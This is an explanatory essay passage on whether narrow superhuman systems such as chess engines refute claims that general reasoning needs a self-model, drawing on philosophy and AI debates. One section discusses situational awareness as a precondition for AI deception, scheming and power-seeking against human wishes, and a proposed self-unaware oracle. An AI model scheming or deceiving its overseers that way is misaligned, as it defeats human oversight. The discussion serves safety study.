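# Can narrow superhuman performance refute claims about what general reasoning requires?

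## The claim, the counterexamples and what is at stake

AI researchers and philosophers of mind disagree about whether a highly capable reasoner has to know anything about itself. Some hold that a system that reasons well in every domain must contain an accurate model of itself. Others point to chess engines, Go programs and automated theorem provers, which surpass people at hard intellectual work, apparently without any model of themselves.

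Stockfish, a free chess engine, is the clearest case. Its developers say that version 18, released in January 2026, is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. Version 19 gains up to 44 more points on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength. The engine's two main parts are a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes in a position, including where the pieces stand and which are under threat, and returns a number for how good it is. The search procedure examines possible sequences of moves and uses those numbers to choose the best one, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains. On the fastest machines, it searches more than 500 million positions a second. None of this requires information that a program named Stockfish exists or that it plays better than its opponent.

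John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made the same observation about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. In *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, McCarthy (2006) wrote that the program's internal language could not express the thought that it was a chess program that considered many more irrelevant moves than a person does. Its designers saw no need for it to do so. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy granted that introspection is irrelevant to many intellectual tasks, but two sentences later he stated that human-level AI will require it. Whether these two views are compatible depends on what the requirement covers.

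### The terms of the dispute

The claim that general reasoning requires a self-model is a *necessity claim*, meaning a claim that nothing can have one property without having another. A *self-model is* information inside a system about its own existence, its place in the world, what it can do or how it works. *General agents contain world models* (2025) makes a necessity claim about a different requirement, a *world model*, which is information inside a system from which one can predict how its environment changes, including in response to actions. A world model need not be complete, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) stresses. Stockfish has a small one, since it contains the rules of chess, which determine the position that follows each move.

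It is easy to mistake a weaker claim for a necessity claim. The forum post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, about large language models, suggests only that metacognition, or reasoning about one's own reasoning, may be convergent, meaning that intelligent beings would tend to develop it because they have to model other agents. A single exception would refute the claim that metacognition is necessary, but not the claim that it tends to develop. People are also the only general intelligence available for study, as Bakshi (2026) points out in *What General Intelligence Requires*, so any human trait can look like a requirement. Bakshi proposes keeping a property on a list of requirements only if a system without it would fail to acquire competence across some non-trivial class of domains.

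A *narrow system* performs well on one fixed family of tasks but cannot be applied to others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives the example of a chess program, which could not find its way to city hall however clever it was. McCarthy traces this sort of limit to people deciding, before the program runs, which phenomena it will take into account. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, represented diseases, symptoms and drugs but not events in time, so a doctor could not tell it that the last patient with the same symptoms had died.

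*Open-ended reasoning* covers tasks that nobody has specified in advance. McCarthy's example is an exam question about how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The examiner expects the student to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But a student might also drop the barometer and time its fall, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. The grader needs to know about physics, janitors and much else, and cannot list all of it beforehand.

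A solver is *world-embedded* when it is part of the world it reasons about, so that the world can change it and its outputs can change the world. McCarthy compares a program that receives typed chess moves with a robot that looks at a real board and moves real pieces. The robot has to identify the position from camera images. Its arm can also knock a piece over, and somebody can trip on its power cable. Stockfish also runs on a physical machine, but that machine is not part of the problem it solves. A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a 2019 forum post, called the engine's side of this divide "Algorithm Land", where an ingenious chess move can be a great event even though physically it is just some transistors switching. Another commenter objected that the divide exists only in people's models, since a running program always has physical effects and might find useful ones by chance.

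A system can be world-embedded without being open-ended. A thermostat responds to a room's temperature and changes it, but is about as narrow as a system can be. McCarthy was willing to credit it with two possible beliefs, that the room is too hot and that the room is too cold, but added that it does not have to know it is a thermostat.

### Four grades of self-model

"Self-model" covers several kinds of information, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

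The most basic grade of self-awareness is telling one's own actions from observed events. A program that learns by reinforcement (trial, error and reward) picks an action and adjusts according to what follows. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* counts even this as self-awareness, because "its own actions" have a special place in the program's model. A program that only fills in missing stretches of recorded text doesn't need to distinguish its own actions from other events.

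Knowing where one sits in the world requires more than knowing facts about it. *Taken out of context* (2023), a paper on language models, borrows an example from analytic philosophy in which a man reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt without knowing that he is Brad Pitt. He has facts about Pitt but lacks the *self-locating knowledge* that they are about him. A language model could likewise contain a full account of how developers train and test models of its type, but not use it during a test because it lacks the information that it is one of those models.

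Self-awareness also includes knowing what one can do. McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, gives the example of a person who is aware of knowing some Russian and French but no Spanish. For machines, the useful knowledge is often of what they cannot do. McCarthy (1995), in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, wrote that a robot in the everyday world would need "quite a lot" of knowledge of its own mind, including the ability to conclude that the information in its memory will not settle a question and that it has to look elsewhere.

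The last grade is knowing how one works. McCarthy wanted SNARK, a theorem prover, to be able to notice that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas (intermediate results). He also describes a general reasoning program that watches a specialised prover and restarts it with tighter restrictions when too many of its results are redundant. This is self-knowledge if the two programs count as a single system; otherwise it is one program's knowledge of another. McCarthy conceded that the boundary of the self may be somewhat arbitrary for computer systems.

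Researchers who study language models use a related notion, *situational awareness*, and sometimes grade it differently. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) uses five levels, from a system identifying itself as an AI to it predicting its own behaviour and modelling the limits of its reasoning. That scale suits systems that already talk about themselves, but it starts too high for chess and Go programs, because one can still ask whether they distinguish their own actions from other events at all.

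The information at each grade may be *inaccurate*. A robot may mistake a jolt it caused for a push from outside. A language model may mistake a test for real use, and a program may overrate its Spanish or be wrong about why it is slow. McCarthy's notes include a machine that knows it may not notice when its battery runs low, perhaps because of a broken sensor. This machine is right that its information about its battery is unreliable. Accuracy cannot mean completeness, though, because a system that predicted itself perfectly would have to simulate itself, including the simulation. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* notes that this leads to an infinite regress. We can sensibly require only that a self-model be accurate enough for the task.

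The grades of self-model matter even for Stockfish. Its search keeps White's moves apart from Black's. Version 18 adjusts its evaluations based on patterns it finds during its own search, and version 19, according to Stockfish's developers, detects the features of the processor it runs on to choose the fastest code. Someone could call these the rudiments of a self-model, but they fall well short of information that there is a chess program, that Stockfish is that program, and that it plays well. So the claim that the engine has no self-model is safe for some grades but arguable for others.

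### Three claims and what would refute them

Three different necessity claims tend to travel under the same words.

- The *strong claim*: superhuman performance in any demanding domain requires a self-model.
- The *open-world claim*: open-ended, world-embedded reasoning requires a self-model.
- The *job claim*: a particular valuable job, such as planning laboratory research, requires a self-model.

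The claims share a logical form: for every system *x*, if *x* meets condition *C*, then *x* has a self-model. They differ in *C*. A counterexample to one of them must therefore meet that claim's *C* and lack a self-model.

For the strong claim, *C* is superhuman performance in any one demanding domain. Stockfish meets this condition with chess. If it also lacks a self-model of the grade in question, the strong claim is false for that grade, however many other systems have such a self-model. A defender would have to deny that chess is demanding or show that Stockfish has the self-model.

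In the open-world claim, *C* stands for open-ended, world-embedded reasoning. Stockfish does no such reasoning, so it cannot be a counterexample, whatever it lacks. Similarly, cyclists without driving licences do not disprove the rule that motorists need one. This is the basis of the *scope reply*, which holds that narrow counterexamples miss the point because those who believe in self-models only ever meant the open-world claim. An engine that cannot refute that claim might still make it more or less probable, and the claim's logical form does not settle whether it does.

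Some writers do limit their claims in this way. The 2025 essay *Does robust agency require a self?* argues that a system needs to maintain a "self" distinct from its surroundings if its agency is to hold up across disruptive or hostile environments. It allows that capable narrow AI, such as the Go program AlphaGo, may be possible without one. McCarthy likewise doubted that self-awareness would help a program that "just computes an answer", and expected it to be more useful to programs that carry on a persistent activity. Stockfish contradicts neither position. McCarthy's two remarks about introspection are consistent with each other for the same reason, since one concerns particular tasks and the other concerns human-level AI.

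For the job claim, *C* is doing the job, in this case planning laboratory research. Chess engines don't do that, so they are not direct evidence about whether it requires a self-model. A narrow system that planned laboratory research without a self-model would refute the claim, even if it could do little else. Claims about other jobs would each need their own counterexample.

The open-world claim is easy to confuse with the job claim, but it implies the job claim only if nobody can do the job without open-ended, world-embedded reasoning. Laboratory research seems to require such reasoning, because experiments fail for reasons that no list includes, and one of those reasons may be the planner's own earlier mistake. That impression could be wrong, however. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recall that people once regarded mastery of chess as a pinnacle of human intellect and revised that opinion after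 machines achieved it.

### Why designers care

If capability does not depend on self-knowledge, engineers might be able to build a powerful system that cannot reason about its own situation. Several arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that the system can reason this way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) calls situational awareness a plausible precondition for an AI to seek power successfully against human wishes, since this may require a sophisticated understanding of its own position. Situational awareness also seems to be a precondition for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later.

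Many researchers expect such awareness to come with capability. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) predicts that the most capable systems will get better at identifying which of their knowledge applies to themselves and at acting on it. *Scheming AIs* (2023) expects fairly full situational awareness in certain kinds of advanced AI by default, unless people make active and informed efforts to prevent it. This leaves open that such efforts could work. But if the open-world claim is true of the grade of self-model that designers want to leave out, no effort could remove that self-model and keep the open-ended ability.

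*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes one such effort, a system that learns a detailed model of the world with no concept of "me". Its users might ask for the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers a cure for cancer within ten years, and then carry out the treatment themselves. The post argues that a system with no information that it is a computation running in the universe would have no route to deception or self-preservation. One commenter doubted that anyone could build it. A system predicts the world better if it has the information that it affects the world, so practical versions of the design could well develop self-models anyway.

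A designer may not want to remove every grade. A research assistant is more useful if it can tell when it does not know something, and the concern about tests and deception is mainly about a model knowing its own situation in the world. But withholding details about that situation may not be enough. *Scheming AIs* points out that a model could lack much self-locating information, such as which server it runs on, and plausibly still have all it needs to start scheming.

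## The view that narrow successes miss the point

The idea behind the scope reply is much older than computers. In Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined machines that look and behave like people, and proposed two ways to tell them from real people. First, such a machine might utter words, but it could never arrange them into a sensible answer to whatever somebody said to it. Second, it might do some things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it worked from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

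Descartes based his second test on a contrast between reason, which he called a "universal instrument" that serves in every kind of situation, and a mechanism, which needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought it practically impossible for a machine to have enough arrangements to cope with every situation in life. He argued the same way about animals, many of which are more skilful than people at some things and show no skill at all at others. If intelligence explained what they do well, he reasoned, they would be better than people at everything. He compared them to a clock, which has only wheels and springs but keeps time more accurately than a person can.

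Descartes went further than defenders of the scope reply. He took lopsided success as a sign that reason is absent, while they hold only that it leaves the question open. His inference is doubtful, because people are lopsided too. A brilliant chess player may be hopeless at running a household, and nobody concludes that this player lacks reason. Descartes's first test has also fared badly, at least on the usual reading, because language models now give sensible answers to almost anything people type. *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bête Machine Doctrine*, which defends a different reading, explains that the usual one commits him to the view that machines cannot imitate some forms of human behaviour, and so exposes him to the criticism that he severely underestimated them.

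The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus borrowed the term "first-step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel for the belief that any improvement in an AI program, however trivial, is progress along a continuum that ends in true AI. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) lists the supposed continuum from narrow to general intelligence as the first of four fallacies in AI research. Her examples include how Deep Blue was hailed as the first step of an AI revolution. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop that Mitchell opened, describes the mistake as assuming that a chess computer's intelligence is continuous with a human being's.

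Mitchell's evidence is mostly historical. In the 1980s, engineers built expert systems from rules that human specialists wrote down. These systems often failed in new situations because the specialists had relied on common sense that the rules left out. Deep-learning systems can fail in a similar way when they learn statistical shortcuts that give right answers in training and wrong ones elsewhere. Mitchell's examples of first-step claims also include the description of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a "step toward general intelligence". GPT-3's successors do now perform a very wide range of work. But GPT-3 learned from text on every sort of subject and was never narrow in the way that Stockfish is, so its history does not show that improving a chess engine leads to anything besides better chess.

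Descartes thought the missing ingredient was reason, and Dreyfus thought it was common sense, which is largely knowledge of the world. None of these three writers says it is a self-model, so someone could accept everything they say about narrow success and still think a general reasoner needs a rich world model but no information about itself.

The 2025 essay on robust agency tries to fill that gap. Its author makes an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaGo but doubts that it extends to systems that people expect to generalise. One reason is that thinking takes effort, so something has to judge how much is worthwhile and where to direct it. Another is that a system that keeps learning in a changing world has to keep adjusting itself, and those adjustments need some fixed point to stay coherent.

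The author admits that this is speculative, and there are two difficulties with using it here. First, "self" in the essay means a process by which something keeps itself going, and the author finds its beginnings in bacteria, which regulate their internal chemistry. Such self-maintenance might not involve much of a self-model. Second, the essay relies heavily on contests in which each side tries to out-predict the other, but Go is a contest too, and AlphaGo won it. This suggests that opponents alone do not create a need for a self. If there is one, it would have to come from the range of things that opponents and surroundings can do when no rulebook limits them.

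### The argument in steps

Put together with the open-world claim, the scope reply amounts to roughly this:

1. In a narrow domain, designers fix the tasks, the rules and the boundary between solver and problem before the solver starts work.
2. In open-ended work in the world, nobody fixes any of these.
3. A solver needs a self-model exactly where they are not fixed.
4. Therefore a narrow system can excel without a self-model, but open-ended, world-embedded reasoning requires one.

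Chess fits the first premise well. The goal is to win, the rules determine what can happen, and nothing on the board depends on the processor that runs the engine. Planning laboratory research fits the second premise. The planner must choose a question worth asking and discover regularities that nobody has written down, and its own mistakes can affect the results.

The third premise needs the most support. When nobody has fixed the tasks, a solver has to decide which to attempt and how, so information about its own abilities is useful. When nobody has supplied the rules, it has to learn them partly from the results of its actions, which requires distinguishing those results from what would have happened anyway. When the boundary is open, the solver's own faults, resource use and past outputs can become part of the problem. For example, a public forecast that a bank will fail may lead depositors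 to withdraw their money. A forecaster that ignores this effect will then misjudge the bank's chances. The same difficulty arises in formal work on solvers embedded in their environment.

Learning from action requires only the most basic self-model, while the forecaster has to account for its place in the world. Neither task obviously requires a system to know that it is an AI or how it works inside. So even if the third premise is true, it may hold only for more basic self-models than its defenders want.

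The word "exactly" in that premise also combines two claims. One is that a solver needs a self-model *only* where tasks, rules and boundary are not fixed, which would explain why Stockfish doesn't need one. The other is that a solver needs a self-model *wherever* they are not fixed, which restates the open-world claim. A reader who doubts that claim has no reason to accept it as a premise. The scope reply is better supported because it depends only on the first two premises, which state how chess differs from open-ended work.

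One can object to the "wherever" half. Suppose the laboratory planner spoiled a sample by ordering too much heat. Technicians could log that sample 14 was overheated without recording who ordered it. That ordinary fact about the world would be enough for the planner to interpret an odd result from the sample. A defender can reply that the planner would repeat the mistake unless it could connect the overheating with its own orders, or that the technicians are doing the self-modelling on its behalf. The second reply makes the claim depend on what one counts as part of the system.

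Domains also vary in how fixed they are, which complicates the argument. A self-driving car has a clear task and published traffic rules, but it will eventually meet a situation that neither covers. Mitchell recalls that several car companies predicted such cars would reach the market in 2020, and were wrong. Driving seems to lie between chess and laboratory research, and the argument doesn't specify where along that range a self-model becomes necessary.

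### What a fortress reveals about chess engines

A small weakness of chess engines gives some support to the first premise. In a *fortress*, the side with fewer pieces has a defence that the other side cannot break, so the game will be a draw however large the difference in material. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* presents a fortress in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them, and Black can survive by moving the king back and forth for the rest of the game.

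A human player can see this quickly. The version of Stockfish used in the post evaluated the position as clearly winning for White. It kept that evaluation until its search reached the point where the fifty-move rule applied, which makes a game a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that relies more on a neural network, did no better. Yet the post puts Stockfish's rating at about 3700, more than 800 points above the highest human rating ever.

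The combination is less strange given how developers test the engine. A commenter explains that every change to Stockfish must pass a series of games in which the engine plays itself. Fortresses are rare, and code for detecting them has historically not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The developers decided in advance that improvement meant winning more games, and the engine is superhuman by that measure. It does not understand every chess position better than every person does, which the developers never required.

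Stockfish's failure on the fortress is hardly any evidence about self-models. A person who had calculated for an hour and got nowhere might realise that their usual method wasn't working and look at the position afresh, which Stockfish doesn't do. But most people who recognise a fortress do it by looking at the board and seeing that the rooks have no way through, which requires no thought about themselves. The same commenter suspected that it would not be very difficult to make a slightly weaker Stockfish without the fault, and mentioned some recent progress. The fortress is therefore decent evidence that designers determine what a narrow system is good at. The post's author uses it to argue that an AI could have gaps that a beginner would notice and still defeat humanity, which should worry anyone who takes comfort in the limits of narrow systems.

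### The same quarrel among philosophers

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether reasoning requires self-knowledge, with animals and small children in the place of chess engines.

Sydney Shoemaker argued that no rational thinker with the relevant concepts could be *self-blind*, meaning unable to know their own mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* entry, he thought a self-blind person would make absurd judgements such as "it's snowing but I don't believe that it is", and might take an aspirin without grasping that they were in pain. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out another of his arguments, which is that rational creatures revise their attitudes in the light of experience to keep them consistent, and that removing an inconsistency rationally requires knowing what one's attitudes are, so a rational creature cannot be self-blind.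 One objection is that the revision could happen automatically, without the creature knowing about it. The notes give the reply that some behaviour, such as running a further experiment to settle a conflict between two beliefs, makes sense only if the creature has beliefs about its beliefs.

Tyler Burge made a similar case for *critical reasoning*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes as reasoning while aware of one's reasons as reasons. A critical reasoner has to judge whether one thought is a good reason for another, which requires knowing what the thoughts are. Burge also assumed that reflecting on our attitudes makes our thinking more rational, and argued that it could not do so unless our judgements about those attitudes were reasonable.

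Hilary Kornblith is the best-known critic of this tradition. Smithies, in *Reflection On*, reports three of Kornblith's counterexamples. Piping plovers draw predators away from the nest by pretending to have a broken wing. Chimpanzees fish for termites. Three-year-olds speak fluently while failing the false-belief task, which tests whether a child understands that somebody can believe something untrue. Kornblith argues that each creature combines information in a way that is sensitive to reasons, without thinking about its own thinking. In *Don't Think Twice, It's Alright*, Kornblith (2019) says that animals and young children have a rich network of beliefs about the world, produced by mechanisms they know nothing about.

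Defenders reply that their claims cover only a particular kind of reasoning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* entry, Burge holds that many animals and human infants think thoughts they cannot reflect on. His claim was about critical reasoning, so the plover does not refute it. Marcus anticipates the objection in *The Space of Reasons as Self-Consciousness*. He argues that drawing a conclusion from several premises depends on attributing all of them to oneself, but he limits this claim to "the sort of reasoning that we do". He says that border collies are better than basset hounds at getting out of trouble, but that this kind of cleverness is not his topic. He adds that machines that mimic conversation need not be reasoners in his sense either.

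The plover is thus to critical reasoning what Stockfish is to open-ended reasoning. Hurley's description of animals in *Making sense of animals* would also suit narrow systems. She writes that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", with reasons for action that are tied to a particular context and do not carry over to others.

One of Kornblith's several answers to the restriction concerns the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which comes from reliable faculties, and reflective knowledge, which also involves understanding how one came by it. Kornblith accepts that the distinction is clear but denies that it is worth making, since one could equally well distinguish knowledge acquired on weekdays from knowledge acquired at weekends. Melis and Blakey likewise reject the idea that the reflective minds of adults differ in kind from those of young children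 and animals, and hold that rationality has its roots in what creatures do without reflecting.

He also argues that requiring reflection leads to an infinite regress. If I must reflect on a belief before I am justified in holding it, then I must also reflect on the belief that my evidence was good, and so on. This argument works against anyone who requires reflection on every belief, but not against the open-world claim, since a system could have some information about itself without having information about all of that information.

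Kornblith's empirical evidence is more relevant. He reviews experiments on *choice blindness*, in which people state a preference, such as strawberry jam over grape, and the experimenter then asks some of them why they chose grape. Very few notice the switch. The rest fluently and sincerely justify a choice they never made, in as much detail as people explaining their real choices. Kornblith argues that we work out how we reached a belief by assuming that we were rational, so our explanations are most misleading when we reasoned badly. Reflecting on a belief tends to make us more confident in it without making it more accurate.

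These findings count against the view that general reasoning requires an *accurate* model of how one works, because people reason about an enormous range of things even though they are often wrong about their own reasoning. The findings don't count against the other grades. Somebody who misremembers why they chose the jam still knows that they are in a laboratory answering questions and that they can't speak Finnish.

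Smithies takes a position between the two camps. He agrees that children and animals can have justified beliefs without being able to reflect, but holds that a belief is justified if it *would* survive reflection by an idealised version of the believer with the same evidence. On this view, reflection is part of the standard for judging a reasoner, but the reasoner need not be able to reflect. Similarly, engineers might need a detailed account of what a machine is and where it goes wrong to assess its work, even if the machine itself had no such account.

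The philosophers' claim is in one respect weaker evidence than it looks, because if critical reasoning means reasoning about one's own attitudes, then of course it requires some knowledge of them. Byrd, in *Why Critical Reasoning Might Not Require Self-knowledge*, claims to be unsure what Burge means by the term and asks why anyone should believe that critical reasoning in this sense happens at all. Burge's argument also does not settle whether planning laboratory research, or any other open-ended work, has to involve critical reasoning in his sense.

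### Is this just moving the goalposts?

The main objection to the scope reply is that it saves the claim by narrowing it. For example, someone says that high intelligence requires self-knowledge. When the speaker is shown a chess engine that has none, they explain that chess was never the kind of intelligence in question.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos called this move *monster-barring* in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue set in a mathematics class. The class is discussing Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. According to the formula, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then a pupil brings up a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil protests that this solid is a monster, not a polyhedron, and offers a definition that excludes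 it. If the definition changes whenever an exception appears, no exception can refute the formula, and nobody learns why it holds.

Lakatos thought some restrictions were legitimate. A proof of Euler's formula begins by removing one face of the solid and stretching the rest out flat. This is impossible with the hollow cube, so the class can limit the formula to solids that do stretch flat. That restriction excludes the hollow cube because of how the proof works, not because the cube is inconvenient.

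A restriction is more likely to be fair, rather than monster-barring, if people stated it before the counterexample appeared, if they have a reason for it apart from the counterexample, and if the restricted claim still rules out something they could observe.

Some writers limited their claims from the start. McCarthy's 1995 claim about self-knowledge concerned robots in the everyday world, and it came two years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Burge also built his restriction into his claim. The essay on robust agency appeared nine years after AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, so its exception for AlphaGo was not a prediction, though it may still be correct. Others did make the broader prediction, including Douglas Hofstadter, who expected in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Those who shared that expectation should say they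 were wrong about chess rather than claim that they always meant something else.

The scope reply does better on reasons. A self-model is useful because a solver's actions, abilities and faults affect the outcome in ways that nobody has specified. Chess has almost none of these unspecified effects, and one could have worked that out from the rules without ever having heard of Stockfish. This is much closer to the stretched-out solid than to Kornblith's weekday knowledge. But these are only reasons for thinking a self-model would *help*. Showing that no system could do without one takes a further argument, since the planner could do without one if the technicians could keep its log for it indefinitely.

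In principle, the self-unaware oracle of the 2019 forum post would refute the restricted claim if somebody built one and it could do open-ended work in the world. But defenders could insist that the system must have a self-model somewhere because it succeeded, or decide that the work was not really open-ended because a system without a self-model did it. If they allow themselves both responses, no machine could refute the claim.

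To rule out those ways of avoiding refutation, defenders would have to say in advance which tasks count as open-ended, which grade of self-model they require, and how to detect it without relying on performance. On the usual reading, Descartes did something like this when he named conversation as an ability he thought no machine could have, and people can now see that he was mistaken.

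## The view that general ability is a bundle of narrow competences

People who hold the *bundle view* think that general ability is just a large collection of narrower competences. Someone who can cook, argue a case, read a map and calm a crying child has four abilities, and "general intelligence" is a name for having a great many. They doubt the claim, made by defenders of the scope reply, that open-ended reasoning differs in kind from playing chess. On the bundle view, a chess engine lacks only the other competences, and a self-model would not supply them.

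Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, gave the idea its best-known form in a theory he called the society of mind. He proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, each too simple to require thought, and that intelligence appears when enough of them join together in the right ways. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) introduces the theory with the idea that the brain's functions come from thousands of specialised subsystems that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Even for Minsky, a lot depends on how the parts are arranged, because collecting mindless parts is not enough to make a mind.

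### Hanson's case for accumulated detail

The economist Robin Hanson defended a similar view in a 2008 online debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts along with some later ones. They argued about whether a single AI could improve itself quickly enough to overtake everyone else within weeks. The answer depends partly on what intelligence consists of. If it comes from a few deep principles, one team might discover them and leap ahead, whereas progress should be slower and more widely shared if it comes from a huge number of details.

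Much of the disagreement emerged in the debate over Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat started in the 1980s. Lenat had earlier written EURISKO, a program that could improve itself to some extent, and concluded from it that researchers overrated *architecture*, the general design of a system. He thought programs learned slowly because they contained so little knowledge. His team therefore wrote common-sense facts into Cyc by hand, hoping it would eventually contain enough knowledge to read and learn by itself. Hanson found this approach reasonable.

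Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained almost nothing but "fake knowledge". He suggested testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a meaningless symbol and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but he thought it would prove to contain no knowledge of the real world. Hanson answered that if somebody replaced every word you spoke or heard with a random symbol, you could no longer hold a conversation, so the test is a bad way to measure the knowledge that conversation requires.

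Yudkowsky thought that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that it is the ability to learn many things rather than the knowledge of them. He pointed out that chimpanzees have brains much like ours, yet nobody can explain to one that Paris is the capital of France. Hanson replied that computers already do many things that nobody can train a chimpanzee to do.

In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds to cities. Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people there have organised themselves, but nobody understands at a deep level why the city works so well, though different people understand different parts of it. Hanson argued that cities improve when people get a lot of details right, and he expected the same of minds. He made the point again in a 2016 book, excerpted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016). In the book, he wrote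 that architecture matters less in a brain than "a mass of capable detail", that many distinct modules seem to contribute to each task, and that people are bad at most mental tasks their ancestors had no use for.

This view explains why superhuman chess programs did not lead to programs that could do everything else. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson recalled that researchers in the 1960s thought a program that could solve chess could surely do anything. They had not appreciated how many kinds of task there are. He said that an experienced researcher could admire AlphaGo and then list the simplifying assumptions that had made Go easier than most problems. He thought the key to intelligence was having many tools, none of them fully general, because specific tools provide most of the value in every other part of life.

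Hanson also said in that interview that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That now looks much too slow, perhaps partly because nobody had to build the tools one at a time. Language models acquired an enormous amount of content, as Lenat and Hanson would have wanted, but they learned most of it from ordinary text by a single method. This supports Yudkowsky's emphasis on learning, but it does not refute the bundle view, since a single method could still produce a bundle of narrow competences.

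### Services that develop new services

A fixed collection of tools will eventually face a task that none of the tools can do. Drexler (2019) answers this problem in *Reframing Superintelligence* by describing AI as a set of *services*, such as translating text or recognising images, that includes the service of developing new services.

Suppose a hospital wants software to spot a rare reaction to a new drug, and no existing service does this. One service would interpret the request and ask the hospital to clarify it. Others would suggest designs, build and test the software, monitor it in use, and upgrade it. These are all tasks in AI research and development, which companies already partly automate. Other services could in turn develop these development services, a regress Drexler calls "loopy, not infinite". He would be inclined to say that we had general, high-level AI if a coordinated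 pool of such services could together do theoretical physics and biomedical research, design spacecraft, and automate most of the work of developing their successors. No single service would need to do all of this.

Drexler thinks people expect advanced AI to resemble a mind because minds are the only high-level intelligence they know. An animal has to exist continuously, change itself as it learns, and act in the world to survive. For an engineered system, all three are optional. This reasoning could extend to self-models. An animal has a use for information about its body because it has to feed and protect that body, while a translation service has no such body to look after.

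That extension goes beyond what Drexler argues. His main claim is that general ability does not require an *agent*, a system that pursues its own goals in the world over time. A system without such goals might still contain detailed information about itself. Drexler also expects translation to improve with knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, and a program that read that widely would come across descriptions of translation programs. His services need to be narrow only in what they do, whereas Stockfish is also narrow in what it has information about.

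Drexler also concedes that a general ability to *learn* might plausibly develop only through human-like experience, since human intelligence emerged from open-ended interaction with the world. He thinks engineers could then apply the resulting skills to limited tasks. So the services he describes might operate without self-models even if the process that produced them involved self-models.

### The dispute over the word "general"

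In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he considers human intelligence highly specialised and its generality an illusion. One of his examples was chess, which he said people are terrible at because they don't have the memory to explore enough lines of play.

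Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. By general intelligence, Hassabis meant something like the ability to *learn* anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought that human brains and today's large AI models come close to this. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. He found it amazing that people had invented chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

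LeCun and three colleagues answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which denies that people have either kind of intelligence. They argue that even if a brain with unlimited resources could learn anything computable, real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots. They add that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer difficult to write a program that plays far better.

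The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hassabis accepts that real systems specialise, and Goldfeder and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that the brain could learn anything given unlimited resources. They mainly disagree about which of these facts should decide whether to call people general.

The open-world claim doesn't depend on whether LeCun is right about the word "general", because people can do many open-ended tasks even though they are hopeless at most computable problems. The online article *general intelligence* argues that people are not perfectly general, since they learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively much easier. But they also worked out special relativity and built skyscrapers without being born with either ability. We can still ask what such achievements require, even if "general" is the wrong word for human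 intelligence.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that true generality is impossible. They base this on the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, the theorem is that no single method of learning or searching is best for every problem.

Suppose that a program sees the first nine digits of a ten-digit string of zeros and ones and has to predict the tenth. There are 1,024 possible strings, because each of the 512 possible beginnings can end in a zero or a one. Whatever the program predicts after a given beginning, it will be right about one of those two strings and wrong about the other. It therefore gets 512 of the 1,024 strings right, whether it predicts that patterns will continue or that they will break.

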